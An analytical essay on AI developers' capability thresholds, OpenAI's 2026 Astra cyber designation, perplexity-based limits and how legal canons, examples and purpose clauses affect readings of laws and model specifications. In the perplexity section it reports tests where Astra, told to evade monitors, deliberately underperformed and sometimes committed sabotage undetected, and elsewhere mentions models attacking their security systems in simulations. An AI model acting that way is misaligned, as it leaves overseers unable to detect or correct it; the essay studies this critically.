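Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally set a threshold that a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely at Anthropic. Specifying remote work excludes the parts of the job that require physical presence. Anthropic's later wording sets the threshold at a sustained doubling of the rate of AI progress.

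Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and has used two kinds. A model reaches the first if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that is trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. It reaches the second if people have used it to speed up AI development substantially beyond historical rates. A model that could do a team's work only at ten times the cost wouldn't reach the first level. The second depends on actual use, so a very able model that nobody had used for AI development wouldn't reach it.

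A model reaches OpenAI's High level when its impact equals giving every researcher at the company a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. A model at this level needs tighter security, mainly to prevent theft of the model.

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in two ways. The first is to be a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI calls a leading indicator because it should give early warning. The second, a lagging indicator, is to produce a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take four weeks at that pace.

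The lagging indicator is fairly precise, but it could come very late. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have built about three new generations of models before it could be sure it had crossed the threshold. The leading indicator is meant to prevent this, but it is vaguer. A model might be superhuman at writing experiments and poor at choosing them, and OpenAI hasn't specified which scientist the model has to outperform.

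### A model that does 80 per cent of the job

Suppose a research project takes one person 100 hours. A model can do 80 per cent of the work ten times as fast as she can. It fails at the rest, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, so she still has to do that herself. The project now takes

80/10 + 20 = 28 hours,

which makes her about 3.6 times as fast.

| Threshold | Verdict on this model |
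|---|---|
| Replaces an entry-level researcher (Anthropic, earlier) | No, because it can't do a fifth of the work |
| Automates a whole research team (Google DeepMind) | No |
| Has the impact of an assistant for every researcher (OpenAI, High) | Probably yes |
| Doubles the pace of progress (Anthropic, later) | Yes, if researchers' time is what limits progress |
| Cuts the time to a fifth (OpenAI, Critical) | No |

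An excellent human assistant who took half the work would cut the project to 50 hours. The model cuts it further, so it seems to pass OpenAI's High threshold comfortably. It would double the researcher's pace even if it worked only 2.7 times as fast as she does. But it could make her at most five times as fast as before, because she would still have 20 hours of her own work even if the model finished its share instantly.

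These verdicts depend on the 80 per cent being a share of the researcher's time. If the model can do 80 per cent of the items on her list but those items take only half her hours, the project takes 55 hours instead of 100. She is then 1.8 times as fast, which falls short of doubling. Limited computing power can also reduce the speed-up. If the project involves another 100 hours of waiting for experiments to run, the total falls from 200 hours to 128, a speed-up of less than 1.6 times. A company could therefore truthfully announce that its model does 80 per cent of research tasks, and readers still couldn't tell from that figure whether the model had crossed a threshold.

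Replacement is probably the worst of these tests as a warning. A company could be making discoveries at more than three times its old rate while reporting that its model still can't do a junior researcher's job. Acceleration is closer to the danger, but someone has to show what caused the speedup. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI disclosed that its progress on one central measure sped up steeply in 2026, and attributed this mostly to long-term investment in research and computing and only partly to automation. If progress doubles and AI is responsible for a third of the increase, it isn't obvious that the AI has met a threshold defined as doubling the rate of progress.

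### Sixteen employees and two tests

Anthropic applied the replacement test to Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. The model did so well on most of the automated tests of research ability that those tests could not rule out that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None believed that better tools and surrounding software could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

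The same employees estimated how much the model increased their productivity. Their answers ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent. As in the invented example, a model that nobody thought could replace a junior colleague was, by the median estimate, doubling its users' output. The model might well have passed a test of assistance, but not necessarily Anthropic's later test, because an employee who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait hours for a training run to finish.

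The survey has some merit because people who use a model every day notice failures that a benchmark misses. Its question also sensibly allowed for better tools, since the capability depends on how people use the model. But it covered only 16 people. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, a result of none out of 16 would be compatible with about one employee in six answering "yes". They were also judging their employer's product, and a "yes" would have made extra work for the company. The estimates of their own productivity, which ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, were guesses.

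In the same month, OpenAI used tests to rule out its High level for GPT-5.3-Codex. The system card described the threshold as "equivalent to a performant mid-career research engineer". This wording is looser than the framework's, since it doesn't mention an assistant, the comparison with 2024 or the condition that every researcher gets one. It is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the threshold. A model that must be *equivalent* to an engineer arguably has to do everything an engineer does, whereas under the framework it could make up for failing at some tasks by being very fast at the rest. But matching one ordinary engineer sounds less demanding than changing the whole company's output.

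Neither test measured that output. In the first, the model had to reproduce changes people had made to a large internal OpenAI codebase, and hidden tests checked the result. In the second, it had to use old code and logs to find the causes of 20 real problems from OpenAI's research, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor on the first and slightly worse on the second.

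That is reasonable evidence that the model was no better than its predecessor at working alone, but much weaker evidence about how much it could help a researcher. A model that couldn't solve one of those 20 problems itself might still help a researcher solve it in an hour by reading the logs and pointing out three odd lines. To test the threshold as the framework words it, OpenAI would have to compare how quickly its researchers work with and without the model. The card gives no pass mark for either test, so a reader can't tell how close the model came to passing.

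### Astra and the missing person

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is based on how little human help a model needs, rather than on whether it matches a particular kind of hacker. A model meets the threshold if, with tools, it can find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A model also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

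OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in an announcement on 1 September 2026. It said the threshold means that the model can find unknown flaws, and ways to exploit them, across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

Those phrases set different thresholds. If a security expert gives a model the name of a web browser and the model produces a working attack by the next day, it meets both descriptions. If the model gets stuck twice and the expert suggests where to look each time, it doesn't meet the framework's description, because a person intervened, but it does meet the announcement's, because nobody guided *each* step. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* had given another version in August, "little or no human guidance", which would probably allow the expert's two suggestions.

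The published evidence doesn't settle which description Astra met. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on these than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

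The results are impressive, but OpenAI's announcement does not make clear how much the experts directed the work. It is also unclear whether the examples, which cover a browser and an operating system, amount to "many" critical systems. A company that wanted to avoid the designation could have argued about "many", "critical" or "all severity levels" for months. OpenAI deserves some credit for reading the terms more loosely, which led to the stricter designation. Its freedom to choose the reading is still a problem, because it could choose a narrower one next time and not apply the designation.

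### What "halt further development" meant

If a model is Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Astra was the first chance to see what this requirement involved.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's assessment of Astra | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Can't rule out Critical | OpenAI pauses Astra activities that don't meet new security controls |
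| 18 August | May be Critical | Some Astra training continues, many workloads remain paused, and the largest planned training run is on hold |
| 28 August | No new assessment | OpenAI restarts a large training run |
| 1 September | Critical | OpenAI still holds back some smaller experimental runs |
| 3 September | Critical | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it was pausing only the internal activities that fell short of its strengthened controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. OpenAI also described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. That pause was a real sacrifice, but it was partly a response to the Hugging Face break-in, which didn't involve Astra, so it wasn't purely compliance with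 the threshold.

OpenAI can defend this in two ways. The word "halt" applies only until the company has *specified* adequate safeguards, and it was specifying new ones from the first day. It also makes little sense to stop safety work or the tests that would show whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved projects into the more secure environments.

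The first defence shows that the instruction is weak, because specifying a safeguard only means writing it down, which a company could do in a few hours. Version 2 of the framework contains no Critical standard, so outsiders have nothing to compare OpenAI's new controls with. The company announced in September that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it had written the standard, built the safeguards and judged them within about four weeks.

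The timing of the designation also matters, because if the duty to halt begins with the designation, a company can avoid halting by finishing its safeguards first. In February, when OpenAI couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, it treated the model as High. If it had followed the same practice with Astra in August, the instruction to halt would have applied from the 7th. But Help Net Security noted that the August statement was preliminary and that OpenAI hadn't yet classified Astra as Critical. By the time it did, it had restarted the large run and was nearly ready to release the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company wouldn't give a release date. The release came two days later.

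The safeguards existed before the public got the model, which is the rule's main purpose, so this isn't necessarily bad for safety. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. In OpenAI's simulated tests where a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task, Sol tried to do so 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. However, people who read "halt further development" in 2025 probably expected something more drastic than what happened in August 2026.

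### The developer as author and judge

In each of these cases the company wrote the threshold, chose the evidence and judged the result, and it can also change the threshold's wording. On 18 August, eleven days after it first failed to rule out Critical, OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework. The revision may well improve the framework, but a company that judges its own models shouldn't change a threshold while it is assessing a model against it, even for a good reason.

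OpenAI's internal checks include its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the board. In its November description of the process, OpenAI says decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so some may not be.

The companies' best reply is that only they have the evidence. Only OpenAI could have built a test from 20 problems that delayed its own projects, and outsiders don't know how Anthropic's researchers spend their time. To find out whether AI had doubled the pace of research at either company, an outsider would need its code, its records of computing use and the cooperation of its staff. Much of this information is commercially valuable, and some of it would be dangerous to publish.

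This reply works better for research than for hacking, because a government laboratory can install the same browser as OpenAI and see whether Astra breaks it. OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies and some safety organisations to test the model. Even for research, the reply only shows that the company has to supply the evidence. Someone else could still judge what the evidence proves, as an auditor does with a firm's accounts. The auditor would need access to the staff and the right to ask for a different test, since a summary written by the company would leave them in much the same position as the public.

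OpenAI now accepts much of this criticism. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that democratic governments, and "not solely" the laboratories, should make critical decisions about frontier safety. OpenAI has also called for mandatory national regulation in the United States based on capability, with common tests and independent assessment. Until a legislature acts, OpenAI's own staff continue to make the decisions.

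### A shared limit

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal for common standards. It calls for companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate and for limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people. These limits can change as safety techniques improve and "as human capabilities grow". Altman and Brockman argue that shared standards would stop careful companies from losing ground to careless ones, and say that OpenAI's own pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that they asked other leading developers to commit to never building superintelligence in a way that gives up human control.

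These limits still compare AI with people, although the main measure proposed for setting them, perplexity, involves no such comparison. OpenAI calls it "our closest approximation of model IQ". The idea comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), who argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI gets most of its ability from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of data, and that the industry should track how well each model predicts.

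Perplexity is fairly simple to calculate. The model reads a text it hasn't seen before and, before each token, gives a probability to every token that might come next. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

A lower log-perplexity is better. If a model gives the two tokens of a text probabilities of 50 and 25 per cent, its log-perplexity is about 1.04.

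The Free Press Journal lists some of the figures that Pachocki published. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in the formula above, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right next token a probability of about 37 per cent and GPT-4 about 40 per cent. Although this improvement looks tiny, GPT-4 could usefully reason through a problem in steps. OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics at scores below 0.8, which would correspond to probabilities above about 45 per cent.

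Pachocki acknowledges that it wasn't obvious in advance that these abilities would appear at those levels. He expects more when models reach 0.68 to 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. A threshold set at 0.7 would therefore give a company a clear place to stop but wouldn't identify the danger. A human comparison such as "can replace a junior researcher" describes the danger quite well, but sixteen people have to judge whether a model meets it.

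The proposal has had a mixed reception. Altman called Pachocki's essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for setting the pace of development but prefers it to computing power alone. That preference makes sense because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which should affect perplexity but isn't reflected in a count of operations.

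PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection by Google DeepMind researchers that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Microsoft's head of AI, like Pachocki himself, has doubts about comparing companies' scores. Comparison is difficult partly because companies split text into tokens differently. If one company's software treats "unbelievable" as one token and another's splits it into three, the second model spreads the same uncertainty over three guesses and gets a better average. Companies could fix this by averaging over letters instead of tokens and testing every model on the same text, but they would have to keep that text out of everyone's training data.

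It would be harder to connect the score to a limit on how smart AI becomes relative to people, because no formula converts a log-perplexity of 0.7 into a number of people or a kind of scientist. Somebody would have to decide how far beyond humans such a model is. The human baseline can also change. OpenAI's framework fixes it at 2024, so that gains from AI count towards the threshold. Under the new proposal, limits can rise as human capabilities grow, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether those include abilities that depend on AI. If they do, a more capable model could raise the limit on its successor by making people more capable.

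Pachocki set no first limit and no date. Altman and Brockman want passing the first threshold to depend on "monitorability", meaning how reliably people and other software can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day Astra was released, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. A rule that each model must be at least as easy to monitor as the last would have held Astra back, though a rule based only on how often the model misbehaved might have allowed its release.

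## Whether examples and stated purposes make readers agree

OpenAI had to decide what "many" and "critical" systems meant before it could classify Astra, and an outsider could have read both words differently. Drafters often try to prevent such disagreements by giving examples or stating a rule's purpose. Lawyers have conventions for interpreting examples and stated purposes, and researchers have run experiments on people and AI models that partly test whether they reduce disagreement.

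### A warehouse robot and a list of three

Suppose a law requires companies to log the actions of "autonomous systems, such as chatbots, coding agents and trading systems". A warehouse owner has a robot that carries shelves to her packing staff. It chooses its own routes, and nobody approves its movements. She wants to know whether the law covers it.

"Such as" normally introduces examples, so the law can cover the robot even though the list doesn't include it. If the drafter had written "namely" instead, the list would be complete and the law wouldn't cover the robot.

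The owner then has to work out what "autonomous systems" means alongside these three examples. Lawyers use two canons, or conventions of interpretation, to do this. Under *noscitur a sociis*, a word takes part of its meaning from the words around it. Under *ejusdem generis*, a general phrase attached to a list covers only things of the same kind as those listed.

The US Supreme Court used the first canon in *Fischer v. United States*, a 2024 case about a man charged over the attack on the Capitol. The statute punished people who tampered with documents or who "otherwise" obstructed an official proceeding. The court read the second part in light of the first and limited it to interference with documents and other things used in the proceeding.

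Ziemnick (2025) explains in *The Association Game* that the difficulty is finding the theme that the listed items share. The warehouse owner could say that chatbots, coding agents and trading systems are all software with no moving parts, which would exclude her robot. A lawyer for an injured worker could say that all three act without anyone approving each step, which would include it. Both themes fit the list reasonably well. Some scholars also argue that judges can use the canon to bring in their own policy preferences.

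Under a further canon, mentioning one thing implies excluding others. This canon has little force for examples that follow "such as", but much more for a list of exceptions. If the law covered every autonomous system "except thermostats and spam filters", the robot would probably be covered, because the drafter had evidently thought about what to leave out. One could infer the same about a program that fits none of the four groups in the European Commission's list of excluded software, although the Commission says no such list can be exhaustive.

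| Wording | Is the warehouse robot covered? |
|---|---|
| "Autonomous systems, such as chatbots, coding agents and trading systems" | Depends on what the three have in common |
| "Autonomous systems, namely chatbots, coding agents and trading systems" | No |
| "Autonomous systems, except thermostats and spam filters" | Probably |

The law might also have a preamble. In the EU, the recitals in a preamble help courts interpret an article but can't override it. If a recital explained that the law was aimed at systems that can cause serious harm before anyone can step in, the owner would find it harder to argue that her robot's moving parts exclude it from the law. The Court of Justice used the GDPR's preamble similarly when it ruled that SCHUFA's credit score was a decision.

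A regulator's guidelines carry less weight. If they listed warehouse robots as exempt, the regulator would probably leave the owner alone, but a judge might not accept the exemption if an injured worker sued.

These conventions narrow the argument but do not end it. *Textualism's Defining Moment* (Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia, 2023) documents choices that regularly divide American judges who all claim to follow the text, including which canons to use. *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside* (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, 2022) distinguishes choosing the canons that lawmakers had in mind from choosing those that match an ordinary person's understanding. If the legislators were thinking only of software but most warehouse owners would read the list more broadly, the two approaches could give opposite answers about the robot.

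### Judges, dictionaries and canoes

Researchers can measure ordinary understanding. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) asked people whether various objects were vehicles, the word in Hart's rule about the park. One group relied on their own concept of a vehicle. A second group got a dictionary definition, "a means of carrying or transporting something", and a third got data on how newspapers and websites use the word. For the second and third groups, Tobia replaced "vehicle" with a made-up word, "ailac", so that they couldn't fall back on what they already knew.

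The first experiment had 206 online participants and ten objects. Some participants had usage data, which consisted of words that often appear near "vehicle", such as "electric" and "motor", and sample sentences that were mostly about cars. Only about half of this group classed a bus as a vehicle.

To find out whether legal training made a difference, Tobia repeated the test with 25 objects on 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 members of the public. The three groups gave very similar answers. Each group split roughly in half over whether a canoe is a vehicle, so even judges with long experience of interpreting laws didn't agree about an everyday word.

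The dictionary definition changed judges' answers a good deal and, in the case of crutches, made them agree less. Among judges relying on their own concept, 8 per cent called a pair of crutches a vehicle, against 32 per cent of those using the dictionary. Two judges picked at random from the first group would agree 85 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for two from the second group.

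Nearly every judge given the dictionary definition said that a canoe was a vehicle, while nearly every judge given the usage data said that it wasn't. A drafter who tests a definition only by whether readers agree could therefore accept one that leads them all to the wrong answer.

Tobia's last experiment comes closest to testing the effect of examples. It had 2,835 participants and covered ten terms, including "weapon", "labor" and "furniture", with 25 objects for each. Some participants saw a full dictionary definition, which for some terms included examples, such as "planes, trains, and other vehicles" for "vehicle". Others saw the same definition with the examples removed.

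Examples made people more restrictive. The odds of including an object were about one and a half times as high with the bare definition as with the full one. The examples also brought readers somewhat closer to ordinary usage, but how much closer depends on how ordinary usage is defined. If a word covers whatever at least 75 per cent of people say it covers, readers of the bare definition were wrong 47 per cent of the time and readers of the full one 36 per cent. With a cutoff of 50 per cent, the figures were 35 and 34 per cent.

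Even with the full definition, at least 85 per cent of readers misclassified the hardest object, whichever cutoff Tobia used. Examples seem to help a little on average, but this experiment gives no reason to expect them to settle the disputed cases, which are the ones that reach a court. Tobia also measured whether readers matched ordinary usage, not whether they agreed with each other. The participants classified objects under a single word, with no surrounding law and nothing at stake.

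### Following the letter in order to agree

Stating a rule's purpose is supposed to help when its wording and purpose lead to different results, as they did for Fuller's passenger who nodded off in the station. In *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2022) found that people across 15 field sites tended to follow a rule's letter over its spirit when deciding whether an act broke it. Most people would therefore probably say that the passenger broke the rule, even if they thought he had done nothing wrong.

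The tendency was much stronger in some places than others, because people differed in how much their moral view of an act affected their judgement of whether it broke the rule. Legal experts were more likely than laypeople to set their moral views aside altogether. These differences matter for a rule like the AI Act, which officials in 27 countries have to apply, or for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

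The most useful finding for a drafter is that players in a two-person game kept even more closely to a rule's literal meaning when they had an incentive to give the same answer but couldn't communicate. The game was part of a set of studies with 5,794 participants in total. Hannikainen and colleagues suggest that when people disagree morally about a rule's purpose, its literal meaning gives them an obvious answer to agree on.

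Two inspectors in different cities are in a similar position if they want to decide consistently whether the warehouse robot needs a log. Neither gains much by considering what the legislature was worried about, because the other may reach a different conclusion. They are more likely to agree if each asks what the words most plainly mean. This works only if the words have one plain meaning, but "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no obvious one and "autonomous" has several.

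A purpose clause could still be useful despite these results. Readers may disagree about a law's purpose because they have to guess it, and a clause would remove the guessing. They may also know the purpose but judge the act differently, and a clause would help much less with that. For example, two people can accept that a law is meant to prevent serious harm and still disagree about whether a robot that sometimes bumps into people causes serious harm.

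### What AI researchers agree about

People can agree about examples without agreeing on a definition. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) asked 98 AI researchers whether each of six technologies was based on AI, without defining AI for them. Most said yes to Siri (93 per cent), number-plate readers (80 per cent) and software that compares police booking photos (74 per cent). Hardly anyone said yes to infrared cameras, and nobody said yes to binoculars.

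The researchers disagreed about the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which 60 per cent classed as AI. It is the item most like the warehouse robot, since both move around a building by themselves doing a simple job. Some of the agreement on the other items came from including binoculars, which nobody was likely to class as AI.

Krafft and colleagues then compared the researchers' definitions with those in 40 policy documents from 2017 to 2019. About two-thirds of the 86 researchers in a second survey preferred definitions based on how well a system reasons or achieves its goals. Fifty-seven per cent of the definitions in the policy documents compared machines with people. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

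The choice affects which systems a reader thinks of. A number-plate reader clearly does a specified task well, but few people would say that it thinks like a human. Krafft and colleagues worry that human comparisons draw policymakers' attention to imagined future machines and away from systems already in use. This may happen less now that people talk every day to chatbots, which seem fairly human. The survey still suggests that a drafter who can't get experts to agree on a definition might get them to agree on most of a list of examples.

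### Rules that AI models have to read

Developers also write rules for their own models, in documents they call constitutions or model specifications. In one training method, a model compares two answers and judges which better follows a written principle. The developer then trains the model on many such judgements. If the judge interprets the same principle differently from one comparison to the next, the training data will be inconsistent.

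*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tests how consistently models read such principles. The researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 for its Claude models, and asked five models from other developers whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", there was disagreement in more than 85 per cent of conversations.

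One of the five most disputed rules required responses to "demonstrate flexibility and clearly prefer human control", which is hard to apply to a response about an unrelated topic such as cooking.

He and colleagues then tested twelve reading strategies, telling all five models to use the same one each time. Most were adapted from legal canons, and they included a narrow reading close to the text and a broad one based on purpose. Disagreement on the five most disputed rules was at or near its highest when the models got no strategy. How much the strategies helped depended on the rule, and only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

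Without further guidance, the models generally interpreted rules broadly. One exception was a rule against "toxicity, racism, sexism, and other forms of harm", which most of them interpreted narrowly. This looks like *ejusdem generis*, the principle that listed items limit the general phrase that follows them. It may be a coincidence, though, because most models also narrowly interpreted a rule about non-western traditions that contained no list.

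The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. For this, He and colleagues used one model as twelve readers by giving it each strategy in turn. They measured disagreement by entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of readers who answer "yes". The result is 0 if all twelve agree, about 0.41 if one dissents, and 1 if they split six against six.

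Small changes in wording nearly eliminated disagreement between readers. A rule that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty had a disagreement score of 0.27. Changing the rule to say that a response must "not promote or condone" them lowered the score to 0.03. The likely reason is that most conversations have nothing to do with torture. A pancake recipe arguably breaks the first version because it doesn't oppose torture, but it clearly satisfies the second.

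That is an improvement if the rule's authors never wanted recipes to denounce torture. It also changes what the rule requires, although most of the seven people who reviewed the chosen revisions saw no substantial shift in meaning. He and colleagues accept that consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intention. Another revision replaced "minimize overall threats to humanity" with "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and entropy fell from 0.41 to 0.03. The new version seems about as vague to a human reader as the old one, so the drop may partly reflect the tendencies of the one model used as a judge.

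Anthropic's 2026 constitution relies much more on reasons. It asks Claude not to undermine human oversight and explains that training is imperfect, that a model could end up with bad values without anyone intending it, and that people need to be able to notice and correct this. A model that understands the reason could work out that it shouldn't hide a mistake from its supervisors, even if no rule says so. But a model confident in its own values might decide that the reason doesn't apply to it. The tests on the 2023 rules can't show whether explanations make models more consistent.

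### The tobacco company and the vaccine essay

OpenAI's Model Spec combines general principles with examples of how its models should respond. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without raising moral concerns. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) examined whether OpenAI's models applied such guidance to new requests.

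In one study, researchers had AI models write more than 410,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other, such as following a user's instructions and avoiding a misleading claim. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and each answer was scored from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value. In a varied set of 300,000 requests, at least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

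All five OpenAI models refused a request for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider the refusals inconsistent with the tobacco example, which they call directly analogous, and with the Model Spec's principles about presenting any point of view.

The analogy is weaker than they suggest. As with the warehouse robot, a reader has to find the common theme, and a single example leaves even more themes open than a list of three. The example seems to cover the essay if its theme is helping with lawful things that damage people's health, but not if its theme is helping a lawful business. The essay also has to argue against strong scientific evidence, whereas a business plan doesn't have to claim that smoking is safe. The models' refusal may still have been wrong under the other principles, but the example alone can't show that.

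Zhang and colleagues also asked three models to grade 5,000 responses against the complete Model Spec. Pairs of models agreed between 68 and 77 per cent of the time, but they would have agreed about 52 per cent of the time if they had flagged the same proportions of responses at random. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.42, lower than the 0.64 that Cihon and colleagues' human raters reached when they scored the autonomy of AI agents.

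In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. One grader passed the response because it contained no false statements, while another failed it because leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. Both are sensible readings of a duty to be factual, and an example about deliberate omissions would probably have led the graders to agree.

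Zhang and colleagues recommend using such disagreements to find where a specification needs clearer definitions or more examples. That seems useful, though the researchers didn't try adding examples and repeating the test. The overall rate of disagreement is less informative, because they designed the requests to create conflicts, and some of the graders' mistakes may have been unrelated to the wording.

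### Do examples tie a rule to old systems?

A common objection to examples is that they anchor readers to the systems the drafter knew. In the invented law, a reader of "chatbots, coding agents and trading systems" will picture software on a screen, and may not think of a robot or a product that hasn't been built yet. The examples would then make the law too narrow as the technology changed.

Tobia's results give this some support. Adding examples to a definition made readers include less. People who saw only typical uses of the word included the least, and many of them rejected buses. This suggests that a list without a general definition would be the riskiest choice. But the examples also corrected some readers who had been including too much. The results don't show how readers would classify a new product that appears years after the list was written, because the participants judged familiar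 things such as canoes and crutches.

General wording goes out of date too. In 2019 Krafft and colleagues recommended the OECD's definition of AI, partly because it described a system's objectives as "human-defined". The OECD has since dropped that phrase. Most of the examples in the survey have lasted better. A number-plate reader, for instance, is still a fair example of AI.

Defenders of examples reply that a drafter can date them and provide for regular revision. A reader who sees "examples as of October 2026" knows that a product from 2028 is missing because it didn't exist yet, so its absence doesn't show that the drafter meant to exclude it. A regulator can also add a disputed case once the dispute is known, as it could with the home-school curriculum. Britain's power to use regulations to list cases of meaningful human involvement works similarly.

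This reply is convincing about products that came later, but updating the list creates a problem for products that already existed. Suppose the regulator adds delivery drones in 2027. The warehouse owner then has a stronger argument than before that the regulator considered machines with moving parts, chose one kind and left hers out. The regulator could answer her by stating that no omission is deliberate, or by publishing a list of the products it considered and decided not to cover.

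None of the Tobia, He and Zhang studies tested dated examples. Researchers could do so fairly cheaply by giving several groups the same definition and asking each group about the robot. One group would see the definition alone, and the others would see it with examples, with dated examples or with a statement of purpose. The researchers would need to record separately whether the readers agreed with each other and whether they gave the answer the drafter intended.
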